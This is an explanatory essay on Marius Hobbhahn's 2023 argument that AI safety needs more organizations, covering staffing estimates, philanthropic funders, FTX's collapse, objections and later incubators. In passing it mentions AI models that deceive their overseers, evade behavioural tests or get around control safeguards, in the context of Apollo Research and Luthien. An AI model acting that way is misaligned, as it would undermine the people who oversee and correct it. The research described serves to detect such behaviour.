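# Marius Hobbhahn's 2023 argument for more AI safety organizations, and what followed

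## AI safety employers and funders in September 2023

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence, including the risk that people lose control of very capable systems. In September 2023 a few hundred people did this work full-time, and outside the AI companies most of their money came from a handful of philanthropists. That month Marius Hobbhahn, a machine learning researcher who had just co-founded an AI safety organization in London, published *There should be more AI safety orgs* on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Hobbhahn argued that many capable people wanted to work on AI safety, that existing employers could not grow fast enough to hire them, and that founders and funders should therefore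 start new organizations. He was reading job applications at the time, which gave him evidence few readers had, but he withheld the details because his hiring round was still open, so readers had to take much of it on trust. He also ran the kind of organization he wanted funders to support, and he warned near the top that the piece was "certainly biased".

### Hobbhahn and Apollo Research

Hobbhahn had tried most of the ways into the field himself. His CV lists doctoral work in machine learning at Tübingen, a part-time fellowship at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, and a 2022 grant for independent safety research. He also went through SERI MATS, a mentored research training programme that later became MATS, where Evan Hubinger supervised his work on deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

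Hobbhahn's November 2023 follow-up, *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, describes his unsuccessful job search in the late summer of 2022. He picked five or six employers and gave himself a 5 to 20 percent chance at each, with about even odds of at least one offer. He reached the final stages at several but received no offers. He thought every employer had made the right choice. A year later, he had conducted 70 to 100 interviews as an employer and found far more good applicants than positions. His own case fits his argument for more organizations, since every employer he applied to had turned him down and he was running a research group within a year. It is only one case, though, and it comes from someone who founded an organization rather than from the rejected applicants who never did.

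Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch on 29 May. Its founders wanted to find out whether advanced models deceive the people who oversee them. They planned to use behavioural evaluations, which test what a model does when researchers prompt it or train it further, and interpretability, which studies the computations inside the network. Apollo wanted both because it expected sufficiently capable models to fool any test of behaviour alone. It hoped eventually to audit the big AI companies' models from outside. Apollo began with a team of eight. Its fiscal sponsor, the established nonprofit Rethink Priorities, held its money and handled its legal and administrative work, an arrangement Apollo intended to leave after 6 to 12 months.

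Most of Apollo Research's early money came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which was and is the field's largest philanthropic funder. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records its grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, an appeal Apollo posted that summer on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to fund, lists about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 in total from a few others. The money covered about a year of work for the existing team. Each further technical hire would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including compute and overheads, and Apollo asked for about $600,000 to make three. Hubinger and another donor, Tristan Hume, gave $300,000 together. Several funders assumed that somebody else had already filled the gap, or gave less because they expected others to give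 more, so Apollo's popularity helped it less than one might think.

In its 2023 hiring round, Apollo Research planned to make two to four offers on its evaluations team and one to three on interpretability, depending on funding, with start dates between September and November. Hobbhahn wrote in the post that the applicants for these three to seven research places could probably staff a handful of new organizations. He based his guess that the field had 2 to 20 times as many able people as places in large part on this applicant pool.

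### Ways into the field

The best estimate of how many people the field's employers had at that time is Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, published in September 2022. McAleese estimated that DeepMind and OpenAI each had about 20 technical safety researchers and that Anthropic had about 15. Company teams like these had the best access to the strongest models and paid far more than anyone else. Apollo Research reported that a software engineer at Anthropic's London office earned £250,000 to £420,000 before equity, and that Apollo's own salaries were two to ten times lower than those at the big companies.

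The independent nonprofits were smaller. McAleese estimated 12 researchers at Redwood Research in Berkeley and about 10 each at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Fund for Alignment Research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI was the largest academic group, with about 25 researchers. A few professors, such as Sam Bowman and Jacob Steinhardt, each had around eight people working with them.

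The largest entry in the count, about 80 people or more than a quarter of the technical field, covered everyone outside the listed groups: independent researchers, people on training programmes, and students. (McAleese names Hobbhahn as an example of a student.) Many independent researchers lived on small grants, most often from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose median grant was about $23,000. A grant of that size could support one person for some months, but the recipient had no colleagues and no guarantee of a second grant.

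All of these places recruited from training programmes. SERI MATS had newcomers work under an experienced researcher for a few months. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, and MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp that Redwood ran twice, taught engineering skills. Even these programmes, which were not jobs, turned most people away. About 460 people applied to the summer 2023 round of SERI MATS and about 60 got in.

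### How many people worked on AI safety

McAleese built the estimate organization by organization, from staff pages, conversations with employees, author lists and LinkedIn. The unit was the full-time equivalent (FTE), so two people working half-time counted as one. The totals were 277 technical FTEs (range 99 to 558) and 86 non-technical FTEs in governance, policy and strategy (range 41 to 203), which McAleese rounded to 300 and 100. The ranges are probably too wide, because McAleese added up the organizations' low figures and high figures separately, and the guesses are unlikely to have all erred in the same direction.

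Estimates of the field's size depend at least as much on what counts as AI safety work as on how accurately people are counted. One reader objected that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington policy institute with 10 FTEs in the table, does not focus on AI safety at all, and thought 55 was a better figure for non-technical work. In other estimates from 2022, Benjamin Todd put the number of technical researchers at about 100, and the careers organization 80,000 Hours put the total number of people at about 300.

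Hobbhahn assumed, without doing his own count, that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. This is almost exactly McAleese's range for technical work. McAleese also fitted a growth curve, which rose by about 28 percent a year for technical researchers and 14 percent a year for the organizations that employed them. The model was rough because it assumed that each organization had grown linearly from zero. At 28 percent a year, the field would take more than nine years to grow tenfold.

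### The funders, and the collapse of FTX

Three institutions made most of the philanthropic grants for AI safety that remained available in 2023.

| Funder | Main sources of money | AI safety grants in 2022 | Median grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Facebook | about $73 million | $265,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | about $7 million | $216,000 |
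| Long-Term Future Fund | individual donors and Open Philanthropy | about $5 million | $23,000 |

The sum fits Hobbhahn's description of "high double-digit millions" a year. Open Philanthropy made more than four-fifths of these grants by value and also supplied about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was growing, and gave about $13 million for AI safety in its first round of 2023. But for a founder who needed a million dollars or more, as Apollo did, Open Philanthropy was the one obvious funder to ask, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund was perhaps another. By a rough estimate, the AI companies spent about $32 million a year on their own safety teams, and none of that money was available to new organizations.

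For most of 2022, AI safety had another large funder, the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to causes associated with effective altruism. The fund opened in February and by August had committed roughly $32 million to AI safety, more than 40 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's leaders resigned, and Fortune (2022) reported that they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants.

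The fund also never paid money it had promised, including a $6.6 million grant to Redwood. Groups that had received FTX money in the three months before the bankruptcy faced demands to return it. People who lost out turned to the remaining funders. Ajeya Cotra started making technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy that November. In a reply to *There should be more AI safety orgs*, she recalled spending the first few months full-time on applicants hit by the collapse, most of them academics, so new organizations had to wait.

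Hobbhahn was not sure how much of the shortage to blame on FTX. He also listed as possible causes the general economic downturn, a lack of projects that could use large sums well, and the rarity of people who can both run an organization and direct research. He suspected that funders were waiting for good proposals while potential founders saw the money shrink and hesitated to make any. Finally, he suggested that funders had grown cautious because earlier bets had disappointed them, and he gave two examples.

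### OpenAI and Redwood as precedents

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do much more good than the money itself. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any group that worked only on reducing risk, so a close relationship with OpenAI would be very valuable. The announcement also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

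OpenAI later became one of the leading developers of the technology whose risks the grant was meant to reduce, and this is the disappointment Hobbhahn had in mind. He called it a starting grant, which is not quite right, because OpenAI was already more than a year old. Open Philanthropy also knew that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art, and wanted a board seat for that reason. The grant is weak evidence about what happens when a funder seeds a small research nonprofit, because OpenAI was not a safety group that later changed its aims.

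Funders may have worried that a new safety organization would end up accelerating AI. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Apollo Research's Manifund appeal, did not understand why Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had not fully funded Apollo. His best guess was that they were terrified of starting another "AI accelerator" or wanted to save their money. Apollo replied that it did not train models, so becoming an accelerator would take a lot of effort.

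Redwood Research is much closer to the kind of organization Hobbhahn was asking for. In October 2021 it described itself as a lab for applied alignment research with ten staff and plans to grow. Karnofsky and Christiano sat on its board. It had started with $10 million and got another $10 million after a year. Roughly a third of its funding went to Constellation, an office it ran for several safety groups. In its first big project, researchers tried to train a text generator on difficult examples until it would never describe an injury. They fell well short, and still found failures in random samples of its output. Redwood then moved to interpretability and brought in dozens of junior people for a short research programme called REMIX, but soon began to move away from interpretability too. Its research team peaked at about 15, or 20 with interns, and shrank to about 10 by early 2023 after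 several rounds of layoffs and departures.

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, said the group's most important mistake was scaling up too quickly. Karnofsky and Cotra had both warned him about it more than once. By September 2023, Cotra handled proposals for new technical research organizations at Open Philanthropy, so Redwood's experience was still remembered there.

Hobbhahn still counted Redwood as mostly a success. He argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that it had at worst produced many very talented safety researchers, and at best had also done valuable science. He singled out causal scrubbing, a method for testing an explanation of how a network computes something. Researchers swap out the internal activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the network's behaviour stays the same. He also thought MLAB and REMIX had been worth trying, both for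 what they taught and for what the field learned from running them. This standard is generous, because an organization can meet it even if its main research fails and half its staff leave, but it is reasonable if the field's main shortage is trained people. A funder who had paid some $20 million hoping for research results could fairly disagree. Hobbhahn gave no figures for how many of Redwood's former staff and trainees had stayed in AI safety.

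## The argument from unused talent, and the objections to it

Hobbhahn opened *There should be more AI safety orgs* by conceding that people should normally join an existing organization, learn from its senior staff and help it grow, because new organizations are hard to build and may run out of money or fail to attract good early staff. He thought AI safety in 2023 was an exception.

Hobbhahn argued that safety employers were turning away many people who could get jobs at companies like Google or Meta, including some who already had them. Apollo had no long track record, so he expected older organizations to be turning away even stronger applicants. He thought those employers would not grow fast enough to hire them. Independent research could take in only a few, since it puts off almost anyone with a family or an established career, and many people work better in a team. (He also thought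 it put off women more than men, but had only anecdotes for this.) Little would be lost if a new organization failed, because many of its staff would otherwise have done no safety work, or would have gone to make AI more capable at a tech company, and they could take what they had learned to another safety group. Hobbhahn thought this would hold even if more than half of the new organizations failed.

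These premises don't quite establish that people should found more organizations. A commenter on the later announcement of an incubator, a programme that helps people start organizations, agreed that a great world would have many more AI safety organizations, but answered only "maybe" both to whether starting many of them would improve the actual world and to whether a programme to help founders would. Organizations differ hugely in their impact, and some do harm, so it matters a lot which ones people start.

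### The talent gap of 2 to 20

Hobbhahn guesses that there are between two and 20 able people for each place. The low figure counts those who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting work, and the high figure counts those who could do so within half a year if they had decent mentoring. The figures differ mostly because the standard for who counts as able is different.

Hobbhahn admitted that he had no solid methodology and hoped someone else would do the estimate properly. Besides Apollo's own applicants, he knew of people rejected by Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood who he thought should clearly be hired by someone. He had also seen the training programmes turn away people who met his bar, and SERI MATS graduates struggle to find full-time work. Other employers told him how many good people they rejected for lack of money or mentors. He gave no figures for any of this.

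Counting rejections can inflate the gap. Hobbhahn applied to five or six employers in 2022, so a hundred people like him would produce five or six hundred applications. He may have allowed for this, but readers can't check. He also doesn't make clear what he counted as a place. If he meant every job in a field of 100 to 500 people, a ratio of 20 implies 2,000 to 10,000 able people without a job in the field. If he meant current vacancies, which fits his wording better, the number would be far smaller. His remark that Apollo's applicants could staff a handful of new organizations is at least consistent with the range. Five organizations of five would need 25 people, which is about four to eight for each of Apollo's three to seven places.

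A few of the people Hobbhahn had in mind commented on the post. Nathan Helm-Burger, a machine learning engineer who had led a team, had spent a year and a half on independent alignment research while safety employers kept rejecting him, and was sick of working without colleagues. He then found a job through the post. Others said they would leave their current jobs for safety work, one of them at lower pay, but saw no way in. Hobbhahn believed that his guess undercounted people like this, who were outside the community and would never risk working alone. Some of them may still find it hard to get in. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* had heard more than once that public health workers are too rigid for the field, and disagreed.

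### How fast the field would have to grow

Hobbhahn also argued from the size of the problem, in a passage he marked as fairly speculative. If solving alignment is about as hard as the Manhattan Project (130,000 people) or the Apollo programme (400,000), a field of 100 to 500 people has to grow 260 to 4,000 times, or by roughly three orders of magnitude. He used Ajeya Cotra's latest public median estimate of 2040 for transformative AI, which left about 15 years, so the field would have to grow tenfold every five years.

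Hobbhahn wanted faster growth because he expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier. He wanted the first hundredfold increase within three to five years, so that people would have time to gain expertise and take on slower projects, and he settled on tenfold growth every two years. The 2033 date alone would require only tenfold growth every 3.3 years, or about a doubling each year, so much of the speed comes from his wish for early growth.

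| Growth path | Growth per year | 300 people after four years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's fitted curve for technical researchers | 28% | about 800 | 28 years |
| Tenfold every five years | 58% | about 1,900 | 15 years |
| Tenfold every four years | 78% | 3,000 | 12 years |
| Tenfold every two years | 216% | 30,000 | 6 years |

Hobbhahn thought a handful of existing organizations could deliver tenfold growth every four years, and that new ones would probably be needed only for tenfold growth every two years. His arithmetic therefore gives no reason to found new organizations if slower growth is acceptable. He could only add that relying on the existing ones would be unwise.

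He probably conceded too much, because McAleese's growth rates imply that the average organization grew by only about 12 percent a year. A group of 12 on the four-year path would have to grow to 120 people, but Redwood peaked at about 15 researchers. Even the slower paths probably require new organizations.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo is weaker, because it compares research staff with total workforces. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to show that employment peaked at 125,310 and that most of these people built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand at most. NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* puts Apollo's peak workforce at 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 in NASA centres and 10,000 in universities, and AP lists seamstresses,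 divers and secretaries among Apollo's 400,000 workers.

Los Alamos had perhaps 4 to 20 times as many people as AI safety did in 2023. On the four-year path, the field would close that gap in about two and a half to five years. But this comparison understates the gap, since physicists also worked on the bomb elsewhere, and NASA's centres and universities together had 86 to 430 times as many people as AI safety. Still, needing ten or a hundred times more researchers is different from needing a thousand times more. The bomb project and NASA also did most of their hiring through contractors, which makes them odd models for a plan to found many small research groups.

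Some people told Hobbhahn that the field should save its money for the final years before transformative AI. He answered that the field would still need people to spend it, and that those people had to start building skills and tools right away. His answer is sound even if the workforce comparison is wrong.

### What founders would otherwise do

Hobbhahn's claim that little is lost if a new organization fails is plausible for someone who would otherwise have no job in AI safety, but less so for the founder. Ben West, commenting on the EA Forum, guessed that most people who can found an organization could also be middle or senior managers in an existing one, and would probably do more good there.

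Hobbhahn replied that existing organizations hired so slowly that a founder could build a team faster than a manager there could. A founder might also have an agenda no existing organization pursued. He granted that West's path was probably better if a handful of organizations with 100 to 500 people in total could handle the problem.

West asked why a new organization would grow faster than an existing one. The usual assumption is that a company's percentage growth does not depend on its size, so growth of 10 percent adds 20 people to an organization of 200 but only one to an organization of ten. But this rule describes existing organizations, and a founder who hires eight people in the first year starts from zero. Most safety nonprofits in 2023 were also too small for the rule to favour them much, though it applies better to the AI companies.

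Later evidence on managers supports West. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes shortages of executives in technical safety and of research managers. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found that leadership posts mostly ask for management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and rarely for research skills. Existing organizations want the people who might otherwise become founders. Zurek (2026) points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that starting new organizations and expanding existing ones both require leaders and operations staff, but found no solid data on whether founders are scarce.

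The money could also be spent on other things. Hobbhahn suggested $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, so a group of five would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million, as much as 20 to 65 median grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. That may well be worth the money, but it is not "minimal".

Magdalena Wache had once agreed with West's side, because existing organizations already have managers and operations staff, and more colleagues means more collaboration. But these organizations did not simply hire more people, and after talking to several of them she concluded that growth is much harder than it looks. Large organizations are harder to manage and don't necessarily save much on overheads. They change direction slowly, and one team's mistakes damage the reputation of the others. She saw the same thing in industry, where companies press staff to work longer hours instead of hiring more people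 part-time.

Another commenter thought an organization of 100 could double in a year if about 20 of its people worked full-time on recruiting and training new staff, but few safety groups had 20 people to spare. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that fast growth can overwhelm the people who supervise new staff. Some large organizations had room for more people but could not get the headcount approved. This supports Hobbhahn's premise that existing employers won't absorb everyone, though a new group will also face the problems Wache raised if it grows.

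Hobbhahn mostly left out universities as employers. One commenter noted that they produce about 75 percent of AI publications, and that 28 percent of new AI PhDs in the US stay in academia. Another comment linked to *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, which predicted that safety research would grow faster at universities than in companies. But Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety work moving towards companies and nonprofits, which have more resources and work faster. A university group also needs a professor to found it, as the first commenter acknowledged, so most of the people Hobbhahn was worried about could not take this route.

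### Research agendas

One of the five objections Hobbhahn said he often heard was that the field lacked great research agendas, and people to lead them, more than it lacked organizations. He replied that people with the experience to lead an agenda usually go to the big companies, so waiting for them would mean founding very few organizations. He argued that others could learn to lead, and he knew many people without that experience who he thought could run an agenda for three to ten researchers. He suggested that a new group could spend a year replicating or extending other people's work, or take on projects that other organizations wanted to outsource, and develop its own ideas later.

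His own examples give this reply little support. They show that junior people can produce agendas, but not that an organization can start without one. He named two fairly junior researchers whose work he would have funded with $500,000 or more, Jesse Hoogland and Kaarel Hänni, and both already had promising agendas. He explained in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* that he had founded Apollo because nobody worked on exactly what he found most important.

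The commenter on the incubator announcement thought Hobbhahn had left out an option: spending time understanding the problem more deeply and forming new approaches. New groups face the same pressures as old ones, so they tend to choose work that is easy to explain and already popular. Six months of funding makes this worse, because a group that tries something risky may have to close when the money runs out. The commenter wanted at least two years of guaranteed funding for exploration. This seems right for groups that want to find new approaches, but replication is still a reasonable way to train people in empirical work.

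The objection may also be getting stronger. MATS Research found that employers mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established agenda. But most of the technical organizations it interviewed expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the experiments.

### Mentorship

Hobbhahn agreed that mentorship was a huge bottleneck. But he argued that every mentor starts out junior, and that many fairly junior people could already mentor well because they had good research intuitions or had managed people elsewhere. Meanwhile, many experienced researchers had well-paid jobs at the big companies and little reason to take on newcomers. More organizations would create more places where people could mentor and learn to mentor.

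80,000 Hours supports his point about management experience, arguing that good research managers need not be great researchers and can come from project management or coaching. But the bottleneck remained two years later. MATS Research heard that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality drops, even when there is money to hire more, so employers look for people who can work almost alone. By Zurek's count, research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, many of them junior.

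This undermines the upper end of the talent gap. Hobbhahn assumed decent mentoring when he estimated 20, so the figure is how many people could contribute if the field did not have the mentor shortage that critics pointed to. AI may shrink the number further. Employers told MATS Research that they expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They also said that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools because they notice when the code is bad.

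### Operations

Before he started Apollo, Hobbhahn worried about finding people to run its finances, hiring and administration. He later stopped worrying because he found many good operations people who wanted to enter AI safety, and because fiscal sponsors could help new groups. He blamed earlier shortages on employers who had presented operations as the work nobody else wanted.

Later evidence counts against this reply more than against the others. Zurek lists operations among the hardest roles to fill in 2026. Organizations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they want programme managers who already know it. Experienced heads of operations are especially scarce. Many generalist posts attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Zurek's evidence is thin, since it rests partly on five interviews and unpublished data, but Hobbhahn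 was generalizing from one organization. He may still be right about a group of five people, which can manage for a while with a sponsor's help.

### Downside risks

Another worry was that a safety organization might change course and speed up AI development. Hobbhahn accepted that this called for caution, but he thought any group with less than about $50 million could not train models close to the frontier, and that funders could choose leaders with a record of caring about safety. Some safety research also helps developers build more capable systems. His examples were AI agents built for evaluations and new findings in interpretability. He wanted organizations to consult trusted outsiders and publish selectively.

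The $50 million threshold addresses only the danger that a small group builds a frontier model itself. One commenter was more worried about leaks of dangerous information, accidental capabilities research, conflicts between organizations, and the unilateralist's curse. The curse is that when many groups can each act alone, the most optimistic one acts even if all the others think it unwise. If each of ten independent groups has a 5 percent chance of wrongly publishing a dangerous result, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 percent.

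The commenter proposed putting new teams under the leadership of existing organizations, with limited access to hazardous information. That would reduce the number of independent decisions but also bring back the slow decisions and shared reputations that Wache described. The proposal makes more sense for work with dangerous results than for most safety research.

### Talent concentrated in a few people

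The last objection was that a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work and already get jobs, so the rest matter little. Hobbhahn replied that even then, 100 to 500 people was probably too few, and that exceptional people get more done with a team. He also asked why the cutoff should happen to fall at the field's current size. A power law looks the same at every scale, so the same argument could justify stopping at 10,000 people or a million.

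This shows that the current size is arbitrary, but not that the next hire is worth the money. That depends on how well employers can pick the best people. Hobbhahn argued in the post that the field should spread its bets because it is hard to predict who will have the most impact. Two months later, in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, he described hiring as mostly meritocratic and was surprised by how well a short interview shows whether a candidate fits. If he was right about interviews, the people employers reject are weaker on average than the people they hire. The two claims are in tension but compatible, since an interview tests whether someone can do a particular job, not whether they will have an important idea in three years.

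Employers' early screening seems much less reliable. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors for MATS, replied that judging people by their CVs is very noisy. He sets applicants a ten-hour task and accepts many who look mediocre on paper.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* treats unequal talent as a reason to bring in more people. If output follows a power law with exponent 2, the best person in a pool ten times as large will be about three times as productive as the best in the original pool. But this assumes people are drawn at random, and employers had already screened the applicants Hobbhahn was writing about, so it is a better argument for recruiting people the field has never assessed. One commenter asked why some safety jobs paid so much if the pool was so large. Employers were probably competing for a few top candidates while many useful ones went without offers.

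## Money and practical help for founders, 2023 to 2026

Hobbhahn ended his post with suggestions for making it easier to found an organization. He wanted funders to offer a "starter package", a standard sum that a small group could get through a fast process. He was fairly sure that more people would try to found organizations if Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced one. His two descriptions of the package differ. One would fund up to five people for about a year, covering salaries, compute, food, office space and equipment. The other would fund five people for six months.

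| | One-year version | Six-month version |
|---|---|---|
| Total for five people | $500,000 to $1.5 million | $250,000 to $500,000 |
| Per person | $100,000 to $300,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| Per person, at a yearly rate | $100,000 to $300,000 | $100,000 to $200,000 |

Both versions pay the same rate at the low end, but the six-month version pays a third less at the high end. The bigger difference is that the funder commits only a third to a half as much money to the six-month version before deciding again. A mistake therefore costs the funder less, but the group has to start raising money again almost at once.

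Hobbhahn expected founders to start small. Two to five people, perhaps straight out of a programme like SERI MATS, could work together for half a year and disband if they found no agenda or didn't work well together. He thought many people were waiting for somebody else to commit first. He suggested using a fiscal sponsor. He also asked for a "standard playbook", a short list of steps for founding a safety organization, and said he might write one later that year.

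Hobbhahn had only recently begun to consider venture capital. There are many more venture investors than donors, and he expected a large market for products that show what a model is doing and where it fails. But a company that takes investors' money eventually has to make a product. He warned founders to check that their strategy fitted the investors' vision and to be honest about their goals. Otherwise they would clash with their investors and fail to reduce catastrophic risk.

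### The funders' replies in September 2023

Ajeya Cotra replied for Open Philanthropy that AI safety was a top priority, that spending would grow, and that she would be excited to fund some new organizations. But she added that someone who started one after reading the post would not necessarily find it easy to get money from her. She was the only person there who worked mainly on technical safety grants, with no team yet and one colleague expected in October. She had chosen not to open a general call for applications because she could not have kept up with them. One reader found this surprising for a funder that had granted more than $300 million for AI risk over about ten years.

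Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person to retrain or do a PhD. In its experience, seed grants often led to complications that academic and career grants did not, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. Its senior staff had not had time to form a settled view on seed grants, so each proposal took a long investigation. Hobbhahn had argued that funders could be relaxed because little is lost when an organization fails. Cotra's experience suggests that he left out some of the burden on funders.

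The Long-Term Future Fund was short of money and strategic direction and was looking for a new chair. Linch Zhang, one of its managers, expected that even if the fund doubled its fundraising, it would support more independent researchers and existing grantees before most new organizations. Zhang also doubted that a lack of staff fully explained Open Philanthropy's caution, because it was unclear how hard Open Philanthropy was trying to hire, and people who could have assessed safety grants, such as Holden Karnofsky, had moved to other projects. Most smaller funders followed Open Philanthropy's lead or kept to projects that looked obviously safe.

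Thomas Kwa argued in a comment that money was the bottleneck. The Center for AI Safety was not hiring because it lacked funds, the Fund for Alignment Research planned to hire only one research engineer in the next few months, and fewer than half of the MATS scholars in that round had received grants for independent research. Hobbhahn had written that founders could apply to five to ten funders associated with effective altruism, but Kwa thought only two of them could give large sums. Vaidehi Agarwalla objected that an organization's inability to afford hiring is evidence of a funding shortage only if its work deserves more money, and that independent research may not suit most junior people. Agarwalla agreed, however, that the field had too few funders. Kwa later edited the comment to say that these organizations' impact was too uncertain to support a confident conclusion.

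The Long-Term Future Fund needed money. Open Philanthropy, by Cotra's account, had money but lacked staff to assess proposals and had not decided how to treat new organizations. Another $10 million would therefore have helped founders much more at the Long-Term Future Fund than at Open Philanthropy. A starter package could have saved Open Philanthropy staff time, since a fixed sum on fixed terms needs less investigation, but someone senior first had to find time to approve the idea.

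### Incubators and other help

Catalyze Impact was founded on nearly the same argument as Hobbhahn's post. When it announced its incubator, it called the small number of AI safety organizations a bottleneck and planned to start a pilot in the second quarter of 2024. The incubator would help participants find a co-founder, learn the necessary skills and meet mentors and funders. Manifund's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* lists the pilot's targets, including at least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs as participants. Catalyze also wanted at least 30 percent of the organizations to raise more than $1 million within a year.

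The pilot took place in London in the winter of 2024/25, with eleven organizations. Catalyze Impact let founders choose between a nonprofit and a company, and at least three chose a company. At least seven of the eleven listed a single founder, although help finding a co-founder was one of the programme's main offers. Most wanted between $100,000 and $700,000, which is close to Hobbhahn's six-month package. TamperSec, which builds a secure box that detects tampering with AI hardware, could use up to $2 million. Some projects were much more directly related to AI safety than others. One planned to run hundreds of AI agents on safety research, while another recorded mouse brains to build computer models of them.

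Catalyze now says it has incubated about 15 organizations and that most have raised six or seven figures. This could mean anything from $100,000 to several million dollars, so it doesn't show whether Catalyze met its 30 percent target. It also doesn't show how many of the 15 still operate. Catalyze's *AI safety seed funding network* connects nonprofit founders with donors who provide about $50,000 to $300,000, with three to six proposals in each round. This is the closest any incubator comes to offering a starter package, but the donors decide case by case.

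Seldon Lab runs a programme in San Francisco for companies that work on AI security and related infrastructure. Seldon Lab says its first batch, which included Andon Labs and Lucid Computing, raised more than $10 million and sold to Anthropic and xAI. It planned to take five to ten teams for the second batch, from January to April 2026, and six reached the demo day in April. Seldon Lab raised money on Manifund by offering an investment in itself instead of asking for a grant.

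One of the teams pitching that day was Luthien, which works on AI control, meaning safeguards that are supposed to hold even if a model tries to get around them. Luthien had also been through Catalyze's pilot, so it had survived for more than a year. The programmes share participants such as Luthien, so adding up their totals would count some organizations twice.

Halcyon Futures, which Mike McCormick founded in 2023, is both a nonprofit and a venture capital firm. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* lists areas where it wants new organizations, including cyber defence and preventing the theft of model weights. Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* quotes McCormick as saying that in two years Halcyon helped founders launch more than 20 organizations and companies and raise more than $300 million in further funding. This is far more than any other programme has reported. The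 average is around $15 million each, but company funding rounds vary so much that a few firms may account for most of the total.

Constellation, the Berkeley office that Redwood once paid for, now houses more than 25 organizations and has run two programmes for founders. The Constellation Incubator lasted four months, offered workspace and introductions, and also took people who did not yet have an idea. Constellation has published no results on what became of its participants. The newer Founders Residency is for people who have already decided what to build. Constellation will take three to six teams for six months from January 2027. It charges nothing, takes no equity and provides no funding, and it expects most teams to arrive with money. Teams without funding can meet funders who make grants of $250,000 or more. Constellation thinks founders at this stage lack the right people nearby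 and candid feedback more than they lack money.

In April 2026, two and a half years after Hobbhahn asked for a playbook, AISafety.com added the closest thing to one, a page for founders called *Founder Toolkit*. Ryan Kidd of MATS had suggested it after repeatedly sending the same links to potential founders. The page lists fiscal sponsors, incubators, investors and guides, and is more a directory than a short list of steps.

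In December 2026 a small team launched a two-week programme in San Francisco for people looking for a co-founder. AI Safety Founders, a community for people who start AI safety organizations, had earlier held a matching event that 50 people attended. When the organizers of the new programme heard that they had funding, they decided to start a week later, though they hadn't designed it yet. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) reports that public posts brought five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam. Emails to selected people worked much better, and the team ended up with 30 participants and had to reject some strong applicants. The programme was due to begin on 3 December, so it has no results yet, but the recruitment suggests that many potential founders don't answer an open call and have to be asked.

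### How the funders changed

Open Philanthropy began by hiring, and Peter Favaloro set up a second team for technical safety grants to supplement Cotra's. He also wrote that when Open Philanthropy tried to find out what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent projects were ready for funding. This fits Hobbhahn's suspicion that funders and founders were each waiting for the other. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical safety research, on which it expected to spend about $40 million. The technical team made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which invites MATS fellows to work as junior grantmakers and possibly help plan new organizations.

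By 2026 the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had adopted much of Hobbhahn's position. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes helping to create missing organizations as part of its job. The funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient says it is hurrying because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because it wants organizations to be ready for a wave of new donations.

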